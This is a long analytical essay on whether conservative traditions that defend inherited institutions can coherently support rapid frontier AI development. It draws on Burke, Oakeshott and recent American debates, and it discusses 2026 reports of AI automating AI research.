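# Whether political traditions that defend inherited institutions can coherently endorse frontier AI development

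## What do these traditions defend, and what are they being asked to endorse?

Burkean conservatives, religious thinkers, communitarians and national conservatives disagree about God, markets and the reach of the state, but they all believe that inherited institutions, such as the family, congregation, school, town and nation, deserve protection from sudden change. Many politicians who draw on these traditions, especially in the United States, also back the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The heads of those companies expect their products to change work, learning, war and government within years. Whether one person can consistently hold both positions depends on what the traditions protect and what the technology is supposed to do.

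### Four traditions

Burkean conservatism takes its name from Edmund Burke (1729–1797), the Irish-born member of the British Parliament who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Burkeans want to keep arrangements that have lasted and adapted over generations, such as common law, property, church and local custom. Their main reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* attributes to Burke, is that institutions hold a practical wisdom nobody can fully put into words, so a reformer who redesigns them from theory will destroy things whose use the reformer never saw. Burke favoured only gradual reform that grew out of experience. Burkeans don't have to support unrestricted markets. Roger Scruton, a leading modern conservative philosopher, thought a market economy was the best route to prosperity but insisted that markets work within customs and moral traditions without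 eroding them.

Communitarians hold that people get their identities largely from communities they did not choose, so the health of those communities is a public concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* lists communities of place, communities of memory such as nations, and small groups that meet face to face, with the family as the standard case. The modern school began as a reply to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and critics supplied the label. The Encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism* record that Alasdair MacIntyre denied ever having been a communitarian and that Michael Sandel preferred "republican". In the 1990s a more practical group around the sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed the welfare bureaucracy and the unregulated market for the decay of common life. Communitarians have already proposed legal limits on economic change, including local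 vetoes over building projects and laws on plant closures, so that a town does not lose its employer overnight.

National conservatives put the independent nation, its people and its religious inheritance at the centre of politics. Their best-known document is *National Conservatism* (2022), in which Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues set out ten principles on behalf of the Edmund Burke Foundation. They describe the traditional family as the source of society's virtues, want public life to have Christian roots wherever Christians are the majority, and oppose handing the authority of elected governments to supranational bodies. They favour free enterprise but add that "the free market cannot be absolute". They also want a Cold War-style programme of public research with military applications, because they see China overtaking the West in fields that matter for defence. Both supporters and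 opponents of rapid AI development could quote this document in support of their position.

Religious thinkers defend some institutions, such as marriage, worship and the day of rest, because they believe these come from God. An institution's source matters more to them than its age, and believers have sometimes demanded abrupt reform where an old custom offended the moral law. The most systematic body of such thought is Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on society, the economy and the state, which popes have developed since the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* of 1891. Under its principle of subsidiarity, a larger body should not take over what a smaller one, such as a family or town, can do itself. This principle protects intermediate institutions, meaning the families, congregations, schools, unions and local associations between the individual and the state. Religious thought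 and Burkean conservatism overlap only in part. Russell Kirk, the American writer who did much to revive Burke's reputation, counted established religion among the traditions that conservatives value, while the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott was a secular conservative.

### Disposition and loyalty

People use "conservative" for two attitudes that usually go together but may lead to different conclusions about AI. One is a general preference for the familiar and for slow, reversible change. The other is loyalty to particular institutions because they are good, holy, or one's own.

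Readers of Burke have long argued over which of these he had. Huntington (1957), in *Conservatism as an Ideology*, asked whether Burke spoke for a feudal aristocracy, for universally valid values, or for established institutions whatever they were. He countered the aristocratic reading by pointing out that Burke also defended established societies in India and America. Crooked Timber's *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization* (2023) discusses a related reading, which goes back to the philosopher Leo Strauss, in which Burke legitimizes existing institutions without prescribing their content.

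If that is right, conservatism is a procedure, and conservatives improve whatever society they were born into in small steps. Critics have mocked this view. James Mill complained that Burke would protect everything "not because it was good, but, because it existed". Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher, claimed that conservatives would have defended the Soviet Union in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry prefers a version in which only living traditions, the ones that grew over time and can still reform themselves, deserve conservatives' support. This version requires a criterion for what is worth keeping, and the entry treats the search for one as unfinished.

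Loyalists have a different difficulty because they disagree about what they are loyal to. Charles Kesler of the Claremont Institute refused to sign the 2022 national-conservative statement because he wanted a distinctively American conservatism that upholds a constitutionalism rooted in the principles of the Revolution. Hazony replied for the drafters in *National Conservatism and Its Discontents* that he remained unconvinced.

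G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, probably gave the most exact account of loyalty. A conservative in his sense wants to keep particular valuable things rather than maximize value. A utilitarian, he wrote, does not mind whether one adds something worth five units without destroying anything or adds something worth ten by destroying something worth five, since the net gain is the same, but the conservative prefers the first. This preference does not depend on ignorance of the future, so better forecasts of what AI will do would not remove it.

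The difference matters in practice. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis, John Ehrett described the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as a strike force of technologists who had no preconceived notions of how the administrative state ought to work. Someone loyal to an older constitutional order, who thinks federal agencies have usurped it, could welcome this. Someone with the conservative disposition would be uneasy about the method, whatever the target.

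The reverse can happen too. Suppose AI companions spread over forty years and marriage slowly declines. People loyal to the family would have plenty to complain about, but the disposition gives little ground for complaint because no single step is sudden. What the disposition protects also changes over time. If schools and courts came to depend on AI, a procedural conservative in 2060 might well defend that arrangement. The complaint that AI is coming too fast therefore needs a separate answer from the complaint that it harms the family.

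### What the companies are building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and tutor a child. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The first term is defined by AI's effect on society and the second by its ability, so AI that replaced most office workers would probably be transformative even if the best people in every field could still outperform it.

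The development of more capable models is also distinct from their diffusion into homes, schools, workplaces and government, and a country could have a lot of one and little of the other.

AI developers are fairly open about the scale of what they plan to build. In *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, McGlynn (2026) recalls Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, describing a "San Francisco consensus" at a technology policy conference in Washington in April 2025. Its adherents expected artificial general intelligence within three to five years, and expected it to be able to extend its own capabilities without human input. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinating at machine speed. In the January 2026 essay where he used the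 phrase, Amodei also doubted that social and political systems are mature enough to wield such power, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that only four years ago AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

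These are interested parties, and a company that needs investors gains by making its work sound momentous. That matters less for the question of coherence, because the builders are trying to do what they describe, and a politician who endorses the project endorses that attempt.

### From acceleration to a ban

Acceleration is the policy of building frontier AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. In the United States, its supporters usually also want preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Restraint is any policy that slows, conditions or forbids the building or release of frontier AI. Mandatory testing, a fairly mild form, requires a developer to check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, before releasing it. In stricter versions, a regulator can block the release. Rules on particular uses,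 such as minors' access to chatbots, limit diffusion but may barely affect development.

Deliberate pacing goes further. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

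In September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, through cooperation among companies and regulation. Nicastro (2026) reported in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported the idea.

A ban is at the far end of the range. It might cover only superintelligence or any model above a set level of ability, and it might be permanent or last until someone shows that the next step is safe. Such a temporary ban comes close to making a burden of proof law.

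### Three claims that do not fit together

The burden of proof, here, is the duty to give good reason before acting, and conservatives usually place it on whoever proposes a large change. A member of one of these traditions who also favours acceleration is in danger of holding all of the following:

1. Whoever would change inherited institutions suddenly, and perhaps irreversibly, bears a heavy burden of proof.
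2. Frontier AI, if it does what its builders intend, will change inherited institutions in that way.
3. Developers should build frontier AI as fast as possible, although nobody has met that burden.

Any two of these are compatible. A person who accepts the burden and expects upheaval will favour restraint until somebody makes the case for going ahead. Revolutionaries and believers in progress can consistently expect upheaval and want it soon. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology can revere inheritance and still want companies to build at full speed. All three together conflict, because accepting the burden means that somebody must meet it before development goes ahead.

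This problem concerns what one person can coherently believe. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, Farrell discusses Vice President JD Vance's speech at the American Dynamism Summit about the awkward relationship between common-good conservatism and Silicon Valley. Vance denied the tension so often that Farrell took the denials as evidence of it. But Farrell also notes that earlier conservative coalitions lasted for decades despite internal weaknesses. Factions with contradictory views can trade votes and favours, but that doesn't make it coherent for one person to hold both views.

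Five ways out are available to such a person:

- Deny that frontier AI is such a break. AI would then resemble electricity or the internet, and institutions would absorb it at their own pace.
- Apply the burden only to change that the state makes. Companies that sell a product and families that buy it are not carrying out anyone's plan for society.
- Argue that the burden has an answer. The benefits might be large enough, or a foreign rival might build the same systems first, so that holding back would protect nothing.
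- Support development while limiting diffusion. Laboratories would keep building more capable models, perhaps for science and defence, and the law would keep them out of, say, primary schools.
- Give up acceleration and accept some form of restraint.

A Burkean could also remove the contradiction by dropping the burden of proof, but that would mean giving up most of what makes the position Burkean. There is still a serious argument for dropping it. The philosopher C. D. Broad objected in 1913 that society's complexity gives us reason to expect unforeseen effects from a reform, but no reason to expect more of them to be bad than good.

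### Three camps on the American right

Luke Nicastro identified three camps on AI within the American right in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative in August 2026. The contradiction between defending inherited institutions and endorsing frontier AI development is a bigger problem for some of these camps than for others.

Nicastro calls one camp the Skeptics and considers it arguably the most conservative, in the sense of wanting to conserve an existing order. Its members tend to come from the religious and populist right; Senator Josh Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox have all voiced its concerns. They worry about displaced workers, the power of a small technological elite, and families, children and towns. Many welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on the dangers of AI and technology, and many remember what globalisation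 did to industrial regions. Their proposals include limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centre construction, though he finds them vague about jobs. Another 2026 essay in The American Conservative, typical of the camp, calls a politics of innovation that ignores residents, towns and counties "abstraction with venture funding", but grants that the people who build the machines deserve a hearing.

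The techno-optimists want to develop and deploy AI as quickly as possible. They expect cures, abundant energy and rapid growth, and they believe that any hesitation could let China dominate the century. They are the smallest camp, but they have money, drive and access to the top of government. The investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen belong to this camp, and Nicastro names Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official now at OpenAI, as probably its most eloquent spokesman. Many techno-optimists never accepted a conservative burden of proof, so endorsing AI doesn't conflict with their principles.

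Most elected Republicans are in the third and largest camp, which is broadly pro-business, pro-growth and against regulation, but has some sympathy for complaints about technology's ill effects. Nicastro cites Senator Ted Cruz as a member who seems to be weighing the competing interests seriously. Others have given AI policy little thought. They generally side with the techno-optimists and make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for their electricity. The contradiction is probably greatest in this camp, among politicians who praise family, faith and community and then vote for rapid AI development.

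Nicastro warns that these are tendencies with fluid boundaries, and some disputes divide people within the same camp. Both the Skeptic and the techno-optimist camps include supporters and opponents of government stakes in AI companies. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want to let American firms sell advanced chips to China, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, both otherwise friendly to AI, oppose such sales. The signatories of the national conservatives' own document include both Peter Thiel, the technology investor, and Brad Littlejohn, who now advises a socially conservative AI policy group and compares unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

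When Nicastro drew the map, the techno-optimists tended to treat the interests of the biggest AI companies as the interests of America. That became harder three weeks later. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. President Trump answered that AI risk was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Pentagon and Republicans in Congress took up the message, arguing mainly that America had to beat China. For the moment, the firmest advocates of acceleration seemed to be in government.

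## Does Burke's caution about sudden change count against frontier AI?

The conservative view that innovators bear the burden of proof comes mainly from Burke and Oakeshott. Burke was attacking the French National Assembly, and Oakeshott, writing in 1956, was describing the conservative temperament. Conservative critics of AI base their case on both writers, so the strength of that case depends on how far the two writers' reasons apply to AI.

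### Burke's argument

Burke argued for caution about sudden change in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), and libertarianism.org reprints most of the argument in an extract titled *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*. He starts from the limits of one person's reason. Governing takes more experience than anyone can gather in a lifetime, partly because effects arrive late. A measure that hurts at first may turn out well, and attractive schemes have often ended badly. A country's prosperity may also depend on causes that look trivial.

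Burke thought that individuals know little and that most of the knowledge a society relies on is in its customs and institutions, "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He called inherited opinions "prejudices" and meant the word as praise. Russell Kirk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a prejudice as the answer that intuition and ancestral opinion supply when a person lacks the time or knowledge to reason one out. Burke observed that thinkers who looked for hidden wisdom in such opinions usually found it. He advised them to keep the prejudice along with the reason for it, because habit moves people to act in an emergency, while a reason alone may leave them hesitating.

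Burke also argues that the living do not fully own the society they inherit. Partners in the pepper or coffee trade may dissolve their contract when they like, he writes, but society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Elsewhere in the *Reflections* he compares English liberties to an entailed estate, which an heir may enjoy and improve but may not sell. On this view, a generation would have no right to risk its inheritance on an experiment, even if everyone in it agreed.

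Burke concluded that people need "infinite caution" before they pull down a structure that has served tolerably for ages, or put up a new one without proven models. He still wanted reform, which he distinguished from change in a 1796 text that Smyth quotes in *There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative*. Change alters the substance of an institution, while reform applies a remedy to a particular grievance, and if the remedy fails, the institution is at worst where it was.

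Ignorance alone does not justify caution about change. As Broad pointed out, if nobody can foresee the effects of a change, the surprises might just as well be good. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, supplies the missing step by dividing the Burkean position into two principles. The knowledge principle holds that society is so complex and changeable that all data and theories about it are highly uncertain. The change principle adds that people typically undervalue the society they have, because they know its faults but can't see those of a society nobody has tried. Reformers therefore tend to overrate what they will gain and overlook what they will destroy. So O'Hara puts the burden of proof on them, and wants change to come in small steps, reversible where possible, with a rigorous evaluation of each step before the next. This is a reasonable answer to Broad if a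 society works tolerably well, but a much weaker one if it doesn't.

### Oakeshott's asymmetry

Oakeshott reached a similar rule from the idea that a conservative is busy using and enjoying what is at hand, and doesn't worry when nothing new is happening. In the passages of "On Being Conservative" that Pollack (2009) reproduces in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d*, Oakeshott argues that innovation is certain to bring loss but may not bring gain. Loss is certain because the total change is always larger than the change someone designed, and it always removes something familiar. Gain is uncertain because nobody can foresee the whole result. Gains and losses also fall unequally on the people affected. The would-be innovator therefore has to show that the change will probably do good on the whole.

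Innovators can meet Oakeshott's standard, a reasonable expectation of benefit, and he describes the kinds of change that are more likely to meet it. He prefers innovations that grow out of a situation to those imposed on it, and a remedy for a specific defect to a general improvement of the human condition. He also favors a slow pace, with pauses to look at the consequences, and thinks the best time for a change is when it is likely to stay limited.

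A model that reads scans in a hospital short of radiologists meets these criteria fairly well, since the hospital knows what problem it is solving and can stop using the model. Superintelligence meets them poorly because it doesn't address a specific defect, and companies and countries afraid of falling behind find it hard to pause and examine the results. Oakeshott ranked innovations that spring from a vision of perfection lowest. Amodei's "country of geniuses" may not go that far, but it is a plan for general improvement.

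### Conti's case against AI

Gregory Conti, who teaches political philosophy at Princeton, applied this tradition to AI at length in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay that the magazine Compact ran in 2026. The essay covers a lot of ground, but the Burkean part of it rests on four premises:

1. AI differs in kind from earlier machines. They made some material process more efficient, whereas AI's builders expect it to surpass everyone in creative and intellectual work.
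2. AI advances so quickly that it breaks the passing of wisdom from one generation to the next.
3. People cannot be responsible for how their lives go if the future is opaque to them.
4. People who are basically content with their society do not gamble it.

Conti concludes that conservatives should want an end to the pursuit of superintelligence. He would also limit the spread through civil society of AI that imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists.

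Conti supports the difference in kind largely by pointing to the industry. He says anyone who calls AI a normal technology has to believe that the people building it are deluded about what they are doing. This is a weak argument, since builders are sometimes deluded, and whether AI is such a break is a matter for evidence. But Conti doesn't need certainty, only a serious chance that the builders succeed.

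The claim about generations is closer to Burke. Conti cites a speech by the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who described young people with no idea whether their preparation for life will be useful and older people with no idea what to advise. He compares the situation to driving in dense fog and quotes Burke's warning that people cut off from other generations would become "little better than the flies of summer". If a society keeps its knowledge in habits, making those habits obsolete destroys the knowledge, even if nobody attacks it.

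It is less clear how much inherited wisdom would become obsolete. A father's advice about marriage or honesty may be as good as ever in 2030, even if his advice about which degree to take is worthless. Burke thought there were no discoveries to be made in morality, so a strict Burkean could see career advice become obsolete and still expect inherited morals to survive. But people learn much of their honesty and patience at work and at school, and it is hard to say what would happen to those virtues if work and school changed beyond recognition.

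On responsibility, Conti argues that choosing between two doors with no sense of what is behind them isn't liberty. O'Hara, in *Burkean conservatism, legibility and populism*, makes the related argument that conservatives in Burke's line value a society that is legible to its members, and traces many populist grievances to innovation that has made society less legible. Still, Conti's premise is too strong. People who came of age in 1914 could not foresee their futures either, and they were still responsible for much of what they did. A more plausible claim is that such uncertainty weakens the link between effort and result over a lifetime, so it becomes less fair to credit people with their success or blame them for failure. That should trouble American conservatives, who have long defended unequal incomes by arguing that people earned them.

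Even so, it doesn't follow that the government should act. To argue that it should, Conti draws on early modern political philosophy, in which one of the great evils of life without government is that the future is too uncertain for anyone to plan. Conti reasons that a state that lets unpredictable technological revolutions befall its citizens has failed them much as it would by losing control of territory.

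Conti bases the premise about gambling on Huntington and the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, who both tied conservatism to satisfaction with the present. He writes that anyone who thinks so little of American society that they would risk it on an existential gamble is not a conservative. He admits that this satisfaction also makes conservatives complacent about injustice. The premise also assumes that declining to build AI keeps the existing society safe, which would be false if a hostile country built it instead.

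Conti objects to the chatbots people already use for different reasons. He argues that professors can no longer set essays as homework, so students lose the exercise that best forms a mind, and that readers can't be sure a person wrote what they are reading. He imagines finding a dead grandmother's letters and not knowing whether the words were hers or came from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He also expects AI to make people more alike by pulling their opinions towards the average, and to leave them with less in common by supplying each person with private entertainment.

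Conti is defending particular goods here, so a slowdown that fully satisfied his worries about pace would leave these complaints untouched.

Conti doesn't want the promised benefits either. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would depend on government payments rather than wages for their income. He thinks this would end capitalism, and he rejects even a generous basic income as unworthy of a species made to produce and achieve. Oakeshott's conservative weighs a certain loss against a possible gain, but Conti counts much of what the builders call gain as loss, so better odds of success would not change his mind.

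### Sanders and Disraeli

Conti complains that conservatives have been muted about AI. Another essay in Compact makes the same complaint, provocatively presenting Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, as the politician with the conservative position. It defines conservatism as a preference for the familiar, even when flawed, over the unknown, and argues that nobody who approves of a society's leap into the unknown is a conservative. Sanders is almost the only politician to have proposed a pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The essay notes that he once tolerated gun ownership and was sceptical of mass immigration, like an older left that wanted to protect working people's way of life as well as raise their wages.

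Whether this makes Sanders a conservative depends on his reasons. O'Hara treats conservatism as a way of thinking that people of other parties sometimes use, and suggests that the social democrat Willy Brandt's careful opening to the communist East may be an example. He contrasts this with Hilda, a character invented by the political theorist Martin Beckstein. Hilda is a communist who joins the Christian Democrats because she thinks her own party's tactics are delaying the revolution. She resists change, but none of her reasons are conservative.

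Sanders is thinking conservatively if he fears what an untried technology might destroy. If he objects instead to billionaires owning it, public ownership should satisfy him, and Conti lists him among the supporters of partly nationalising the AI companies. He probably holds both views. The essay's criticism of Republicans holds either way, because a pause can be the cautious policy whatever motivates its sponsor.

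Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, drew a milder conclusion in Compact (2025). He wrote after the House of Representatives voted on 22 May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Yingling saw a contradiction in a party that had once laughed at utopias and was now helping technologists who promised heaven on earth. He countered them with Kirk's warning about a "cult of Progress" and Oakeshott's preference for present laughter over utopian bliss.

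Yingling took a positive rule from Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative statesman who extended the vote in Britain in 1867. Disraeli thought that change was constant and that what mattered was whether a country carried it out with respect for its people's customs, laws and traditions. On this view, AI is coming, but how it arrives is still open. Yingling therefore made a modest request, that the moratorium on state laws lapse after two years so that Congress would have to keep up. He cited as precedents targeted laws that Republicans had passed or signed, such as the 2008 act against genetic discrimination and an earlier one on children's privacy online.

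Conti and Yingling both appeal to the conservative tradition, through mostly different thinkers, and reach very different conclusions. They seem to disagree mainly because Yingling trusts legislators to correct mistakes as they appear, while Conti considers it naive to build first and regulate later.

### The means of change

Burke also wrote that a state without the means of some change has no means of conserving itself. He was praising how the English acted at the Restoration of 1660 and the Revolution of 1688, when the country had no king and they replaced the missing part of the constitution while keeping the rest. The maxim is therefore about a state's ability to repair itself. An opponent of any ban on AI could quote it as a warning against refusing new things, but it doesn't oblige anyone to welcome a change that comes from outside the state.

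If the ability to repair is what matters, the maxim counts against steps that nobody can take back. A legislature can repeal a ban on superintelligence the following year, but it may not be able to undo superintelligence, and it can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download. The ten-year bar on state regulation also does poorly by this standard, since it would have kept states from fixing problems during the years when they were most likely to find them.

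Conti's position also faces some difficulty here. A permanent ban on a whole class of technology might leave a country without something it later needs for its defence, and repeal would come too late if other countries already had the systems. Burke's maxim fits a temporary or conditional ban better than a permanent one.

### Does the argument reach firms and markets?

Both Compact writers shorten Burke when they quote him. The Sanders essay warns against "perilous adventures", but the full phrase in the *Reflections* is "perilous adventures of untried policy", which a government undertakes after flatterers have lulled it into overconfidence. Conti's broken chain between generations comes from a sentence about people breaking it by repeatedly altering the state to suit passing fashions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes clear. Burke had governments in mind both times,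 whereas frontier AI comes from companies with a product to sell.

A supporter of acceleration can argue that Burke's caution applies to government rather than commerce. Burke was content to let coffee traders end their partnerships at will. *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (Online Library of Liberty, 2024) quotes Oakeshott, who saw no inconsistency in being conservative about government and radical in almost every other activity. A deeper reason to treat markets differently is that when many firms try things and millions of customers keep what works, nobody has to rely on a private stock of reason to plan the whole. On this view, a regulator who bans a technology because of a forecast looks more like the planner Burke distrusted than the company does.

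But Burke's reasons don't depend on who makes the change. If a town's habits contain knowledge that nobody can write down, the town loses that knowledge whether a decree or a product ends the habits. Jon Askonas gives an example in Compact's *Why Conservatism Failed*. After the Second World War, American plants that had made ammonium nitrate for bombs began to make it for fertiliser, and the price collapsed. Farmers who stuck to the old methods went bankrupt. Crop rotation and mixed farming gave way to rows of a single crop, and farmers had little use for the thrift and self-reliance they had learned from the old methods. Children became less useful on the farm, so farmers had fewer of them and then needed migrant labour at harvest.

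Nobody in government had set out to remake the rural family. Askonas concludes that conservatives spent decades fighting ideas while technology and the pursuit of profit dissolved the things they cared about. He puts a lot of weight on one chemical, though he also mentions industrialisation and the growth of cities. His example is enough to show that a market can overturn inherited ways without anyone planning it.

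Other conservatives have made the same argument. An August 2026 essay in Deseret News answers the commentator Ben Shapiro, who had blamed resistance to AI on a left that hates innovation. It describes the Luddites, English weavers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, as people defending their families and an old way of life, which is a conservative aim. It also quotes Scruton's warning about a society in which the market is the only restraint on business.

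Burke was concerned about private power too. Near the start of the *Reflections*, in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, he says that liberty becomes power when people act in bodies, and that sensible observers wait to see how it turns out, especially with "new power in new persons". He also led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the East India Company, a trading corporation. O'Hara notes that Burke used the trial to criticise the empire's disregard for local religion and culture. The precedent is imperfect because the company was ruling territory by then, but Burke didn't think a commercial charter excused what the company did to an old society.

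The appeal to markets works best for diffusion, where millions of buyers make small decisions by trial and error and can change their minds (though Conti doubts that they can). It works badly for the development of superintelligence, where a few companies are pursuing an announced goal with consequences for everybody. More than a thousand of the industry's own employees have said that competition stops any one of these companies from slowing down alone.

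Extending Burke's caution to companies doesn't automatically justify state control. A new licensing agency or a worldwide treaty would also be untried policy, and whoever proposes one bears a burden of proof too. Smyth notes that conservatives have long denied that only the state acts for political reasons. People who run workplaces, churches and clubs also maintain a shared way of life. On that view, the heads of AI companies personally bear the burden of proof, whether or not the law requires them to meet it.

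### Where the institutions have already decayed

Burke's presumption in favour of existing institutions is weaker when those institutions have declined. Askonas thinks much of American life has declined too far to conserve, including two-parent families, churches, local newspapers, stable jobs and amateur sports. He concludes, "We can no longer conserve," and thinks the remaining task is to build. A conservative who agrees might see little reason to protect what is left of these institutions from AI.

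O'Hara accepts part of this. He thinks a conservative in Syria in 2016 might have welcomed radical change, because things were so bad that a failed reform could do little further harm, although the innovator would still have had to argue for it. He also thinks that Margaret Thatcher's first government was largely conservative in this sense, because it addressed specific faults in an economy that people across the political spectrum considered sick, whereas her later deregulation of finance came from theory and addressed no particular problem. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, goes further. He reads Burke as defending order, meaning institutions that fit together and preserve what people have learned from experience. Where order is missing, a conservative has reason to promote change that would create it.

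Burke faced the same plea on behalf of the French. He granted that their old constitution had fallen into disrepair, but compared it to a castle that still had its foundations and some of its walls, and said they should have repaired it. The United States of 2026 is surely closer to that castle than to Syria. In a reply to Askonas, the Acton Institute objects that he deliberately defines tradition narrowly, treating it like a commodity to be replaced when it becomes inefficient. On a wider definition, more of it may have survived than he allows.

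People who defend AI by arguing that institutions are already decaying also need a standard for what a healthy institution is. Smyth considers whether conservatives must preserve bad institutions too, and finds that neither answer gives them a complete and believable political theory. Someone who wants AI because families are already failing has chosen not to preserve bad institutions, and needs to explain what a sound family is and how AI would help restore it. Askonas recognizes this, and wants people to decide what a good life is, build technologies that support it, and restrain innovation where it is destructive, which is very different from building frontier AI as fast as possible.

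Even in an emergency, Burke wanted change confined to the part of the institution that had failed. A town with a bad school might follow this rule by trying an AI tutor there. The rule is much harder to follow with a general-purpose model, because the same children can use it at home for company, their parents' employers can use it at work, and their minister can use it to write sermons, whether or not anything was wrong with the family, the firm or the church.

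## Can a conservative make the case for building frontier AI?

James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), thinks Conti draws the wrong lesson from conservatism. In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), he wrote that he "couldn't disagree more" with the claim that conservatives should oppose advances in AI. People on the right who share his view have four main arguments. AI may be an ordinary industrial change that institutions can absorb. Free enterprise and invention may be part of Americans' inheritance. Families and towns may depend on growth to survive. And a government that regulates in a hurry may also be acting without knowing the consequences.

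These arguments don't combine well. An ordinary technology probably won't bring extraordinary growth, and if AI is extraordinary, it is riskier to wait and see which laws it needs.

### AI as one more industrial change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who were not writing for conservatives, make the fullest case for treating AI as ordinary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reject the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

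Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that discoveries take time to change how people live. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use them, and use then spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so daily life can stay much the same for years after a burst of invention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of jobs consisting of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

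A conservative can draw heavily on the view that AI is a normal technology. On this view, hospitals, courts and schools would adopt AI one tool at a time and could drop the tools that failed, which is close to the gradual change that Burke and Oakeshott accepted. Restraint might even be the rash policy, since Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also call existing institutions an important source of stability, although they think the institutions need serious reform.

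However, Narayanan made the forecast conditional in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. The example given was recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, so that each generation of models could speed up the next.

### How much AI research AI now does

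AI companies began to publish figures on AI's role in their own research in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The share had been under 1% in February, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

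OpenAI instead measured the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the share at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a finished model).

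METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

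Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Patel now expects it by 2030, but earlier in 2026 would have said it would take most of a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040.

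Narayanan responded to the company figures in a September note about Anthropic's chart. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He also pointed out that none of Anthropic's research had reached the top level of automation on the company's own scale.

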